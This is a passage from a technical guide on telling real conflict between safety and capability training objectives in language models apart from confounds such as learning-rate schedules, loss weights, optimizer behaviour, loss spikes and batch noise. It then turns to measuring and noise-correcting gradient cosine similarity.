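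Many checkpoints were this close to the limit, but runs moved away from it when the learning rate had decayed far enough or when the batches were small. Some short-term roughness is therefore normal in a healthy run with only one objective. However, at a peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated limit averaged only a tenth of the rate in use, and rates this far above the best range led to a higher final loss.

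### Warm-up and decay

Training programs usually raise the learning rate gradually from near zero, a phase called warm-up, and lower it later. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that a very short warm-up consistently led to loss spikes and plateaus near the end of the warm-up, and suggested that a higher peak rate needs a proportionally longer warm-up. If safety training starts as a new stage with its own short warm-up, an early spike may come from the learning rate schedule.

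A new stage can also change the level of the curve. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, describes such a change in the largest, which has 375 billion parameters. Partway through pretraining, its developers switched to a new data mixture, discarded the optimizer's running averages and warmed up the learning rate again. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the switch and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. It was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase, 240,000 steps later. The two losses measure prediction on different text, so the increase doesn't mean that the model had become worse. If the new mixture had contained safety data, the same jump could easily have been mistaken for interference. Testing checkpoints from both sides of the switch on one fixed set of held-out examples would show whether the model had become worse at predicting them.

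Learning-rate decay usually makes the loss drop, and part of the drop comes from reduced noise. Consider one parameter with loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, trained with gradients that contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The noise keeps pushing the parameter away from the minimum, so the average loss settles at

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta\lambda)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}.$$

With $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, the excess loss is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. Cutting the learning rate tenfold removes about nine-tenths of the excess loss without moving the minimum.

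A drop in loss from learning rate decay can hide damage. If decay lowers the capability loss by 0.05 while newly added safety data raise it by 0.03, the curve shows an improvement of 0.02. It is therefore best to compare checkpoints at the same point in the same schedule. Averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints has an effect similar to decay, and *K2-Horizon*'s developers used it in place of decay at the end of pretraining for five of the six models. Applying the same averaging to two runs before comparing them removes much of the noise and takes little compute.

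### When a lower learning rate really reduces the damage

Lowering the learning rate does more than tidy the curve. Halving it also halves the first-order damage that each capability step does to the safety loss, but it halves the capability progress per step as well. The damage per unit of progress is

$$\frac{\Delta L_s}{-\Delta L_c}\approx\frac{-g_s\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2},$$

which doesn't contain the learning rate at all. For the conflicting pair of gradients used earlier, $(4,3)$ and $(-4,3)$, it equals $7/25=0.28$.

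The curvature of the safety loss adds to this cost, and the amount it adds depends on the learning rate. With the curvatures from the same example, and ignoring the curvature of the capability loss, the cost is about 0.30 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.52 at 0.1. Lowering the rate can remove the 0.24 that curvature adds at 0.1, but not the other 0.28. After equal numbers of steps, the run with the lower rate will look safer partly because it has learned less, so a fair test compares runs at equal capability gain.

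Kalra and colleagues offer a low-compute way to find the learning rate at which one objective starts to damage another. They compute an update direction from one loss and find the smallest learning rate at which a single step in that direction raises the other loss. The search doubles or halves the trial step until it brackets the threshold, then narrows the bracket. It needs no second derivatives, and the version for a single loss typically takes five or six evaluations. In the earlier example with a cosine of $+0.28$, the threshold is $2\cdot7/122\approx0.115$. When the gradients conflict, the threshold is zero because even a tiny step raises the other loss.

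Kalra and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model, using various mixtures of mathematics and general web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on general text tolerated steps only about a tenth as long as the losses on the other tasks did. All the losses tolerated the longest steps at about 70% general text. The researchers then trained the model on a billion tokens at several mixtures and learning rates. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest with little general text and a high learning rate, but those settings reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The best compromise was a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ with about 60% general text, close to the predicted 70%.

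None of these losses measured safety, but the definition works for any two losses, so a developer could use the loss on held-out refusals as the one to protect. The definition would still test only one step at a time, so it could miss damage that builds up over thousands of steps that each look harmless.

### Loss weights, units and token counts

When the safety loss has a small weight, even a large change in it barely changes the combined loss. Suppose the capability loss is 2.0, the safety loss is 0.5 and the safety weight is 0.01, so the combined loss is 2.005. If the safety loss doubles to 1.0, the model's typical probability for each token of a safe answer falls from about 61% to 37%, but the combined loss rises by only 0.005, to 2.010.

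If the total loss varies by about 0.02 from batch to batch, this change is invisible on the curve. Averaging about 130 batches before the change and 130 after it would make it barely detectable, if nothing else changed. But the capability loss would normally be falling at the same time, and a 0.25% drop in it would cancel the rise. With a very large safety weight, the total loss can instead hide a decline in capability.

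Changing a loss weight during training shifts the combined loss curve even if the model stays the same. In this example, raising the safety weight from 0.01 to 0.5 immediately adds 0.245 to the combined loss. For the same reason, the combined losses of two runs with different weights are not comparable.

The units of a loss act as a hidden weight on it, so giving two losses equal weights doesn't guarantee them equal influence on training. Elich and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates depth in images, where an error in centimetres is numerically a hundred times larger than the same error in metres. In language models, a loss in bits is 1.44 times the same loss in natural-logarithm units, and a reward might run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. On the image tasks that Elich and colleagues studied, gradient lengths varied more between tasks than between examples of one task, but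 the angles between gradients showed no such consistent difference.

Token counts can have the same effect. In a batch with equal numbers of 20-token refusals and 400-token mathematics solutions, the refusals contribute less than 5% of the weight if the program averages the loss over all tokens, but half if it first averages within each example. If the program adds up the token losses without averaging, the total also depends on the batch's length. At a loss of 0.5 per token, a batch of 8,000 tokens has a loss of 4,000 and a batch of 12,000 tokens has a loss of 6,000, though the model predicts both equally well.

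Logging each objective's unweighted loss per token, along with its weight and token count, remedies all these problems.

### How gradient descent and Adam respond to scale

With plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every gradient by 10, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate tenfold. Switching the loss from a mean over tokens to a sum can therefore push a stable run far past the stability limit.

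Adam responds differently. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives its update as

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 multiplies both $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ by 10, so the step hardly changes unless the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters.

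This protection applies when all the loss terms are scaled by the same factor, and it mostly fails when only one term's scale changes. Elich and colleagues proved that Adam cancels a constant change in one task's scale for parameters that serve only that task, such as a separate output layer. Adam doesn't cancel the change for shared parameters, because it alters the mixture of gradients that Adam averages. A language model trained for safety and capability usually shares nearly all its parameters between the two, so the loss weight still matters a great deal.

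The weight on the safety loss may not affect training in the way a developer expects. Suppose one parameter receives a steady gradient of 1 from capability alone, and another receives a steady gradient of 1 from safety alone, which a safety weight of 0.01 reduces to 0.01. The second parameter moves a hundred times more slowly than the first under plain gradient descent, but at the same speed under Adam. If the two objectives instead pull equally hard in opposite directions on the same parameter before weighting, the small weight means that capability determines the update almost completely. The safety weight is therefore a poor guide to how much safety training changes the model. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* notes that in the extreme case where each task has its own Adam optimizer, scaling a task's gradients has practically no effect, so its experiments scaled the learning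 rates instead.

Adam also takes time to adapt to a new scale. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger, $\hat m_t$ adjusts faster than $\hat v_t$ when the decay rate $\beta_2$ is at its default of 0.999. After ten steps, the update is nearly five times its normal size. With $\beta_2=0.95$, it is about 8% larger than normal. A sudden increase in the safety weight can therefore make the loss jump for reasons that have little to do with gradient conflict. Repeating the change gradually, or with a lower $\beta_2$, would test this explanation.

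### Loss scaling in low-precision arithmetic

"Loss scaling" also refers to a numerical technique that doesn't change how much each objective counts. The 16-bit format float16 can't properly represent nonzero numbers smaller in magnitude than about $6\times10^{-8}$, so very small gradients become zero. To prevent this, the program multiplies the loss by a large number, such as 1,024, before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number before the step. The resulting parameter update is correct apart from rounding.

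Loss scaling can still distort the curve. Many programs adjust the scale automatically, skipping a step and reducing the scale whenever a gradient becomes too large for the format. If the log records the scaled loss by mistake, the curve jumps with each adjustment. A small safety weight can also make the safety gradients vanish. With a weight of 0.01, a gradient of $10^{-6}$ becomes $10^{-8}$, which float16 rounds to zero if the scale is too low. The log should therefore contain the unscaled loss, the current scale and the number of skipped steps. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers and usually needs no loss scaling. *K2-Horizon* used it for most of its computation.

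### Loss spikes without a second objective

Spikes are common in ordinary pretraining, where the model only learns to predict text. *K2-Horizon* identifies them by comparing the loss $y_t$ at each step with its recent median $m_t$:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}.$$

MAD is the median distance of recent losses from their running median, and the constant makes $z_t$ comparable to a number of standard deviations. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps.

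By this definition, the 3.7-billion-parameter model had 225 spikes in its final training history, and the 36-billion-parameter model had 30. Both models were trained on the same batches in the same order with the same peak learning rate, but their architectures differed. So neither the data nor the objective alone can explain the number of spikes.

The learning-rate schedule seems to affect when spikes occur. In *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same team, most spikes came in the first 40% of training, while the learning rate was decaying. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model also had a decaying rate, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with 43% to 67% in the runs that kept a constant peak rate. If a developer adds safety data late in a constant-rate run, some of the spikes that follow would probably have happened anyway.

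Some loss spikes come from the optimizer. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) links them to $\hat v_t$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which shrinks when gradients stay small and makes Adam's steps too large for the curvature. In a language model with 187 million parameters, lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 consistently reduced the number of spikes.

Other distortions come from the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated thousands of times. The remedy was to filter them out. Sorting the data had also placed duplicate documents at regular intervals, which caused 16 brief drops in the loss in each training phase. A developer who saw one of these drops after changing the safety data might mistake it for progress.

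*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that a few tokens with enormous losses account for most of the height of a fast spike. Leaving out as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall, so the tokens were not simply bad data.

Replaying training from an earlier checkpoint can help separate the possible causes of a loss spike. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. After a restart from step 196,000, training passed the same point without trouble. If the replays used the same batches, a bad batch alone cannot explain the spike, and the state of the parameters or optimizer must have contributed.

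A spike may also do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports several spikes in a model trained jointly on text, biological sequences and molecular structures, a mixture in which interference would be an obvious explanation. The paper attributes them to occasional batches with unusually large gradients, and reports no meaningful damage when held-out loss was compared before and after each prominent spike. Making the same comparison separately for safety and capability would show whether a spike in a combined run did lasting damage to either.

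### Batches, clipping and smoothing

Small batches make the loss curve noisier, and mixing two objectives adds more noise when the proportion of each varies between batches. If each of the 32 examples in a batch has a 10% chance of being a safety example, the number of safety examples per batch has a standard deviation of about 1.7. With a loss of 0.5 on safety examples and 2.0 on capability examples, that variation typically moves the average loss by about 0.08. If training instead alternates between whole batches of each kind, the curve swings between 2.0 and 0.5 at every step.

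How batches combine data sources can affect the model as well as the loss curve. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of presenting several data sources to 750-million-parameter language models: mixing them in each batch, cycling through them one batch at a time, and choosing one at random for each batch. Mixing gave the best average accuracy on four tests. A rough curve from alternating batches may therefore come with a real drop in performance, which a developer could wrongly attribute to the objectives themselves.

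Batch size and learning rate also affect direct measurements of conflict. In the image experiments in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023), learning rate affected the share of conflicting gradients more than network width or depth did. Batch size, which was varied on only one dataset, had about as much effect there as learning rate. Conflicts often became more frequent late in training, while the loss fell steadily.

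Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit. This can prevent a spike, but it can also create interference. If the capability gradient has length 0.5 and a perpendicular safety gradient has length 10, clipping their sum to length 1 shrinks the capability part to 0.05. With plain gradient descent, that step makes only a tenth of the capability progress it would make without clipping, even though the two gradients don't conflict. The gradient length before clipping and the share of steps clipped are both worth recording. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, clipping affected about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

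Smoothing happens after training and changes only the plotted curve. A moving average with a half-life of 50 steps shrinks a one-step spike to 1.4% of its real height. Half of the spikes in the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model lasted four steps or fewer, so a smoothed curve would hardly show them. Restarts remove even more spikes, because the published curve usually omits the steps a run abandons when it returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the same *K2-Horizon* phase, 69% of the spikes were in abandoned steps.

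Spike detectors can miss a sustained increase in loss. *K2-Horizon*'s detector takes its median over the most recent 1% of the run, about 2,100 steps in the first phase, so an increase that lasts more than half that time becomes the baseline. *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on spikes in another family of optimizers, warns that its detector can miss a persistently high loss and therefore also reports the held-out loss.

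### Spike-free pretraining

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining a one-trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes, which it attributes to an optimizer called MuonClip. MuonClip adds a safeguard to Muon, an alternative to Adam. The safeguard limits the attention scores, which determine how strongly the model connects one token with another. If the largest score exceeds a threshold after a training step, MuonClip scales down the parameters that produce it. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 200, for example, it would halve the scores.

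MuonClip doesn't make training stable at every learning rate. *Musec* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that both Muon and MuonClip diverged on a small language model at a learning rate of 0.5, while its own method still converged. A report of zero spikes also depends on how the developers define a spike and whether they count spikes in discarded branches. Most importantly, this kind of pretraining has no separate safety objective for capability training to interfere with.

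The table lists the main confounds, what they look like and how to check for them.

| Confound | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Spikes or divergence, perhaps only in the combined run | Replay from the same checkpoint at half the rate |
| Learning rate too low | Smooth but very slow progress, or an apparent deadlock | Try higher rates; compare at equal capability gain |
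| Short warm-up or a new stage | Early spike, plateau or change of level | Lengthen the warm-up; test both stages on the same held-out data |
| Learning-rate decay | Sudden drop that can hide damage | Compare at the same point in the schedule, or average checkpoints |
| Small safety weight | Flat total while the safety loss rises | Plot each loss separately, before weighting |
| Units or token counts | Jumps that follow example length; one objective dominates | Record loss per token and the number of tokens |
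| Sudden change of weight with Adam | Brief spike just after the change | Change the weight gradually or lower $\beta_2$ |
| Low-precision loss scaling | Jumps by fixed factors; skipped steps | Record the unscaled loss, the scale and skipped steps |
| Batch size or composition | Noise, or regular swings between levels | Fix each objective's share of the batch; use larger batches |
| Gradient clipping | Smooth curve but slow progress on one objective | Record gradient lengths before clipping |
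| Unusual or duplicated data | Spikes or dips at particular batches | Inspect the batch; replay it from an earlier checkpoint |
| Smoothing or discarded branches | Few visible spikes | Plot every step, including abandoned ones |
| Optimizer or architecture | Different spike counts on the same data | Keep both fixed when comparing objectives |

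## Measuring the cosine similarity of safety and capability gradients

A loss curve mixes the effects of the data, the loss weights and the optimizer. The gradient cosine similarity shows more narrowly whether, at one point in training, a small gradient step that lowers the capability loss would raise or lower the safety loss. Multiplying a loss by a positive number changes the length of its gradient but not the direction, so the loss weights and units that distort the curve don't affect the cosine at a fixed checkpoint. They do affect which checkpoints a run passes through.

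A researcher measures the cosine by choosing a safety loss, drawing independent batches of safety and capability examples, computing both gradients with the parameters frozen, and repeating this over many batches and checkpoints. Each choice can change the result. With small batches, the raw cosine is often close to zero even when the objectives conflict strongly.

### Choosing the safety loss

If training already includes a safety loss, its gradient is the one to measure, because it contributes to the weight update. Ordinary fine-tuning on a customer's data has no safety loss, so the researcher has to choose one.

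The simplest safety loss is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, computed only on the answer tokens. Its gradient reflects the length and wording of the refusals as well as the act of refusing. If the capability data are long worked solutions and the refusals are two sentences long, a conflict between their gradients could come from the difference in length. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) addresses a similar problem with 35 datasets that put the same benchmark questions into different answer formats, so that task and format can vary separately. A comparable control for safety would be a set of harmless questions with answers as short as the refusals. If their gradient opposes the capability gradient just as strongly, the conflict isn't specific to safety.

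Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, instead compared two datasets whose answers contained the same insecure code. In one of them, the user explained that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. On an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, gradients from the two datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. However, Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them, and predicting the effect of a training step requires the original gradients. If this was the mean over both datasets, subtracting it could have been enough to make the gradients opposed. For example, the gradients $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting their mean, $(3,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose cosine is $-1$.

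Another option is the divergence from the safe model, which measures how far the current model's token probabilities on harmful requests have moved from those of the original. It needs no written refusals, but it behaves badly at the start of fine-tuning. At the original parameters $\theta_0$ the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and has no direction. Close to $\theta_0$ it is approximately

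$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $F$ is its curvature matrix, which has no negative curvature in any direction. After one capability step, $\theta-\theta_0=-\eta g_c$, so the safety gradient is $-\eta F g_c$. If the capability gradient has barely changed, its inner product with the safety gradient is $-\eta\,g_c^\top F g_c$. This is negative whenever the step changes the model's answers to harmful requests, even if the answers become safer. An early conflict measured with this loss is therefore nearly guaranteed and shows very little.

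A preference loss uses pairs of answers and rewards the model for making the safer answer more probable than the other. In direct preference optimisation, a common version, each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. A pair with no margin between the answers has a weight of 0.5, while a pair with a margin of 5, on the scale the loss uses, has a weight of 0.007. A few difficult pairs can therefore determine the direction of the gradient, and a batch of 64 pairs may be as noisy as a batch of five.

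In reinforcement learning, the safety gradient is the average gradient of the sampled answers' log-probabilities, weighted by reward. It points towards higher reward, so the researcher has to reverse its sign before comparing it with the gradient of a loss. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that a group of answers with identical rewards therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, a group of 16 answers will consist entirely of refusals 85% of the time, so most of the computation will add nothing to the safety gradient.

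### Drawing batches at a frozen checkpoint

Both gradients have to be computed at the same checkpoint. Gradients logged during a run that alternates between safety and capability batches don't qualify, because the parameters change after every batch. Freezing the checkpoint also lets the researcher average each gradient over far more batches than a training step would use, limited only by the available compute.

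The capability batches should come from the training data, since the aim is to predict what training on them will do. The safety batches should be held out from training, because a model can memorise its safety examples, and the gradient on memorised examples is small and unrepresentative.

Noise depends on the number of independent examples, which can be much smaller than the batch. Ten paraphrases of one harmful request may provide little more information than one. For GRPO, Wei and colleagues count each prompt's group of answers as one independent example, because the answers share a baseline.

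### Choosing the parameters

The change in the safety loss depends on all the parameters that training moves, so the whole-model cosine is the default measure. The whole-model inner product is the sum of the inner products in each layer, and layers with large gradients dominate it. Suppose both gradients have length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of $0.2$, and length 2 in another, with a cosine of $-0.9$. The inner products are 20 and $-3.6$, and the whole-model cosine is $16.4/104\approx0.16$. A small capability step would lower the safety loss overall, despite the strong conflict in the second layer. Recording each layer's inner product and squared gradient lengths gives both the per-layer and whole-model cosines with almost no extra computation.

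Many fine-tuning runs freeze the original model and train only adapters, small added matrices that modify its layers. The relevant gradients are then those of the adapter weights, and the cosine for the full model could have a different sign. LoRA, a popular adapter method, adds the product of two matrices to each layer it modifies. One of these matrices usually starts at zero, which makes the other's gradient zero, so a cosine measured at the start of training reflects only one of the two.

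*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* deliberately excludes the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back, so that two datasets don't look similar just because their answers share vocabulary. This makes sense for comparing what datasets teach, but for predicting damage, it omits part of the training step if training changes those tables.

Using only the output layer saves more computation but adds a fixed error, because it ignores all the other layers. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this error from the random error of compressing a gradient. Better compression reduces the random error but cannot reveal a conflict in the omitted layers.

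### Memory and random projection

One gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A study with 64 safety batches and 64 capability batches at each of ten checkpoints produces 1,280 gradients, or about 41 terabytes. Storage on this scale is a common obstacle. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa) notes that traditional compression methods also run into memory limits.

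A random projection shortens the gradients while approximately preserving their inner products. One common version, CountSketch, assigns each entry of the gradient at random to one of $k$ buckets, multiplies it by a random sign, and adds up the entries in each bucket. Both gradients must use the same bucket assignments and signs. When two entries share a bucket, the random signs make the resulting errors in the inner product average to zero. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) shows that the inner products remain correct on average when the program compresses each parameter matrix separately and joins the results, so it never needs to store the full gradient as one vector.

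With $k$ buckets, the error in the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. For 65,536 buckets this is 0.004, and the 1,280 gradients shrink to about 336 megabytes. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) used this size and warns against using only 128 dimensions, where the error of about 0.09 would have been comparable to the signal. It also describes a bug in an earlier version, which kept the first 65,536 parameters instead of compressing all of them. Those parameters covered only about 43 rows of the model's token table and missed the tokens the experiment was about.

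### Baselines for a cosine near zero

In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two independent random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.000012. By that standard, a cosine of $-0.01$ would be overwhelming evidence of conflict, because it is more than 800 standard deviations below zero.

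This comparison is misleading because gradients don't spread evenly over all the dimensions. If two independent noise vectors have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction, the typical size of their cosine is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions. If a single direction carries 10% of the variance, the typical cosine is at least 0.1, however many parameters the model has. The effective number of dimensions is hard to guess. Schioppa's results for pretrained language models challenged earlier assumptions about a related quantity, their intrinsic dimension.

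The baseline therefore has to be measured. It consists of the spread of the cosine over many independent pairs of safety and capability batches, and the cosine between the capability gradient and the gradient on neutral text with the same length and format as the safety examples. If the gradients on cooking recipes and refusals both have a cosine of $-0.02$ with the mathematics gradient, the conflict is not specific to safety.

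The cosine between the neutral-text and mathematics gradients can also be clearly positive, because all the datasets teach the model common words and punctuation. Suppose the cosine with the mathematics gradient is 0.10 for neutral text and 0.02 for refusals. The refusal gradient is less aligned with the mathematics gradient than the neutral-text gradient is, but a small gradient step on mathematics data would still slightly lower the loss on refusals.

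### How noise shrinks the cosine

Batch noise pulls the measured cosine towards zero by an amount that a short calculation can predict. Write the safety gradient on a batch as $\hat g_s=g_s+\varepsilon_s$, where $g_s$ is the gradient over all the data and $\varepsilon_s$ is the noise. The noise averages zero and shrinks as the batch grows. Its size relative to the gradient is the noise scale, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define in its simple form as

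$$b=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|g\|^2},$$

the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the full gradient. In a batch of $b$ examples, noise and signal have the same expected squared length.

When the safety and capability batches are independent, their noise has no effect on the inner product on average. But it makes both gradients longer. For a safety batch of $B_s$ examples, the expected squared length is

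$$\mathbb E\|\hat g_s\|^2=\|g_s\|^2\left(1+\frac{b_s}{B_s}\right),$$

and the same holds for capability. Dividing the inner product by the inflated lengths gives

$$\text{measured cosine}\approx\frac{\text{true cosine}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{b_s}{B_s}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{b_c}{B_c}\right)}}.$$

Suppose the true cosine is $-0.3$ and each noise scale is eight times the batch size. The denominator is $\sqrt{9\cdot9}=9$, so the measured cosine is about $-0.033$. A researcher could easily report this as no conflict.

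Wei and colleagues tested the version of this formula in which only one gradient is noisy. They trained small networks to control a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, and estimated the exact gradient at each checkpoint from about two million attempts at the task. They used the noise scale from large batches to predict how closely the gradients of smaller batches would match the exact one. The median error was 0.003 for the robot and 0.015 for the pendulum. The error was largest, at 0.047, for the pendulum's smallest batches, where the length of the gradient varied most between batches, although the formula assumes it is fairly stable.

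In the same experiments, the noise scale of GRPO's reward gradients averaged 13 attempts in the easiest setting and 4,032 in the hardest. At 4,032, a batch of 64 attempts shrinks the cosine with an exact gradient by a factor of eight. If both gradients were this noisy, the factor would be 64.

Noise also makes individual measurements vary. In the example with a true cosine of $-0.3$, if the noise spreads evenly over 100 effective dimensions, the measured cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.1 around its mean of $-0.033$. About 37% of batch pairs would give a positive value, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if there were 10,000 effective dimensions. The share of training steps with a negative cosine therefore depends on the batch size and the noise as well as on how strongly the gradients conflict.

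### Correcting for the noise

The correction uses a second, independent batch for each objective. The cosine between two safety gradients, $\hat g_s$ and $\hat g_s'$, would be 1 without noise. With noise it is about $1/(1+b_s/B_s)$, which is exactly the quantity needed to undo the shrinkage:

$$\text{corrected cosine}=\frac{\cos(\hat g_s,\hat g_c)}{\sqrt{\cos(\hat g_s,\hat g_s')\,\cos(\hat g_c,\hat g_c')}}.$$

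In the example, both within-objective cosines are $1/9$, so the denominator is $1/9$ and the corrected value is $-0.033\cdot9\approx-0.3$. *When does training on downscaled images yield the same gradients?* (2026) applies this correction to gradients and traces it to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) uses the same reasoning to predict how closely two independent estimates should agree on the direction that separates a language model's internal activity on harmful requests from its activity on harmless ones. At every depth of the model, the prediction was within 0.0008 of the measured agreement.

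The two batches for each objective must be as large as the batch in the main measurement. If the researcher splits each original batch in half, the noise ratio in each half is 16 instead of 8, and the within-objective cosine falls to $1/17$. Using that value would turn $-0.033$ into $-0.57$. The Spearman-Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses in a study of how consistently models answer questions, converts the half-batch value $r$ into the full-batch value $2r/(1+r)$. Here it gives $1/9$, which is the correct full-batch value.

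The two batches must also have no examples in common, because shared examples add the same noise to both gradients, which raises their cosine. If the batches in this example shared half their examples, the within-objective cosine would be about 0.56 instead of 0.11, and the corrected cosine would be only $-0.06$. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.95 between a gradient and a reference computed partly from the same samples, and an average of 0.84 in a separate check with disjoint halves. The first was computed from compressed gradients and the second from all the parameters, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

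When the within-objective cosines are small, the correction becomes unstable. If the true value for both objectives is 0.11 but the estimates are off by up to 0.05, the corrected cosine could be anywhere from $-0.21$ to $-0.55$. The correction also multiplies the error in the main cosine by nine. If one of the within-objective estimates is negative, the square root may not exist.

Noise alone can make the measured cosine negative. In *GRAIN*, Bui, Yao and Wang (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and split every batch at random into two halves. In a run that failed to learn the task, the halves had both a negative cosine and unusually short gradients in 43.2% of steps. In a successful run with a different random seed, the figure was 12.4%. The halves came from the same task, so their true gradients were identical and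 the negative cosines were due to noise. A negative cosine between the safety and capability gradients in 40% of steps may therefore also be due to noise rather than a conflict between the two objectives.

The best remedy is more data. Averaging 64 batches at the frozen checkpoint reduces each noise ratio in the example from 8 to $1/8$. The raw cosine is then about $-0.27$, and the correction is small. With several estimates, it is also better to average the inner products and squared lengths before dividing, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) does when it splits a gradient into components. Averaging the ratios would give great weight to the few with tiny denominators.

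Most training programs already compute a batch in several smaller pieces, which is enough to estimate the noise scale without any extra passes through the model. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) gives the formulas. With $A$ pieces of $M$ examples each, gradients $g_m$ and average gradient $\bar g$, the noise and signal are

$$P_N=\frac{AM}{A-1}\left(\frac1A\sum_m\|g_m\|^2-\|\bar g\|^2\right),\qquad P_S=\|\bar g\|^2-\frac{P_N}{AM},$$

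and the noise scale is $P_N/P_S$. Take eight pieces of four examples, with an average squared length of 3.0 for the pieces and a squared length of 0.6 for their average. The noise is about 11.0, the signal 0.26 and the noise scale 43. Treating all of the 0.6 as signal, and leaving out the correction to the noise, would give a noise scale of only 16. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* warns about this bias, which comes from the noise that remains in the average gradient.

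A high within-objective cosine shows that a gradient is reproducible, but the gradient can still fail to train the intended behavior. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) compared gradients from the two halves of up to 2,048 sampled answers. Their agreement rises with the number of answers if the gradient contains a real signal and stays at zero if it is pure noise. Because agreement alone could not show that the direction was useful, the paper then took one step along each gradient and measured accuracy on held-out problems. Similarly, refusals of a single kind of request would produce a very reproducible safety gradient that might have little to do with safety on other requests.

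### Repeating the measurement during training

A single checkpoint may not be representative, so both the cosine and the noise need to be measured repeatedly throughout the run. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises during training as the loss falls. Wei and colleagues saw it rise sharply in the pendulum task once performance stopped improving, because the true gradient became small. Rising noise can make a constant conflict appear to fade. If the true cosine stays at $-0.3$ while both noise ratios rise from 1 to 8, the raw cosine goes from $-0.15$ to $-0.033$.

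Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, found a related effect in OLMo-2 models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Gradient variance grew as the parameters moved away from their starting values, and it grew faster with distance in the larger models. The researchers moved the parameters in random directions instead of training them, so the variance could grow differently during a real training run.

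Noise also distorts comparisons between datasets. In *When does training on downscaled images yield the same gradients?*, gradients were noisier for images with fewer tokens, which shrank the raw cosine more for those images. Similarly, a dataset of short coding answers could appear to conflict less with safety than one of long mathematics solutions just because its gradients are noisier.

The researcher can estimate an error range for the corrected cosine by recomputing it with different parts of the data left out. Wei and colleagues divided their batches into eight groups and left out one at a time. For safety data, the groups should consist of whole prompts or families of similar prompts, because otherwise the range will be too narrow.

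### The step that Adam takes

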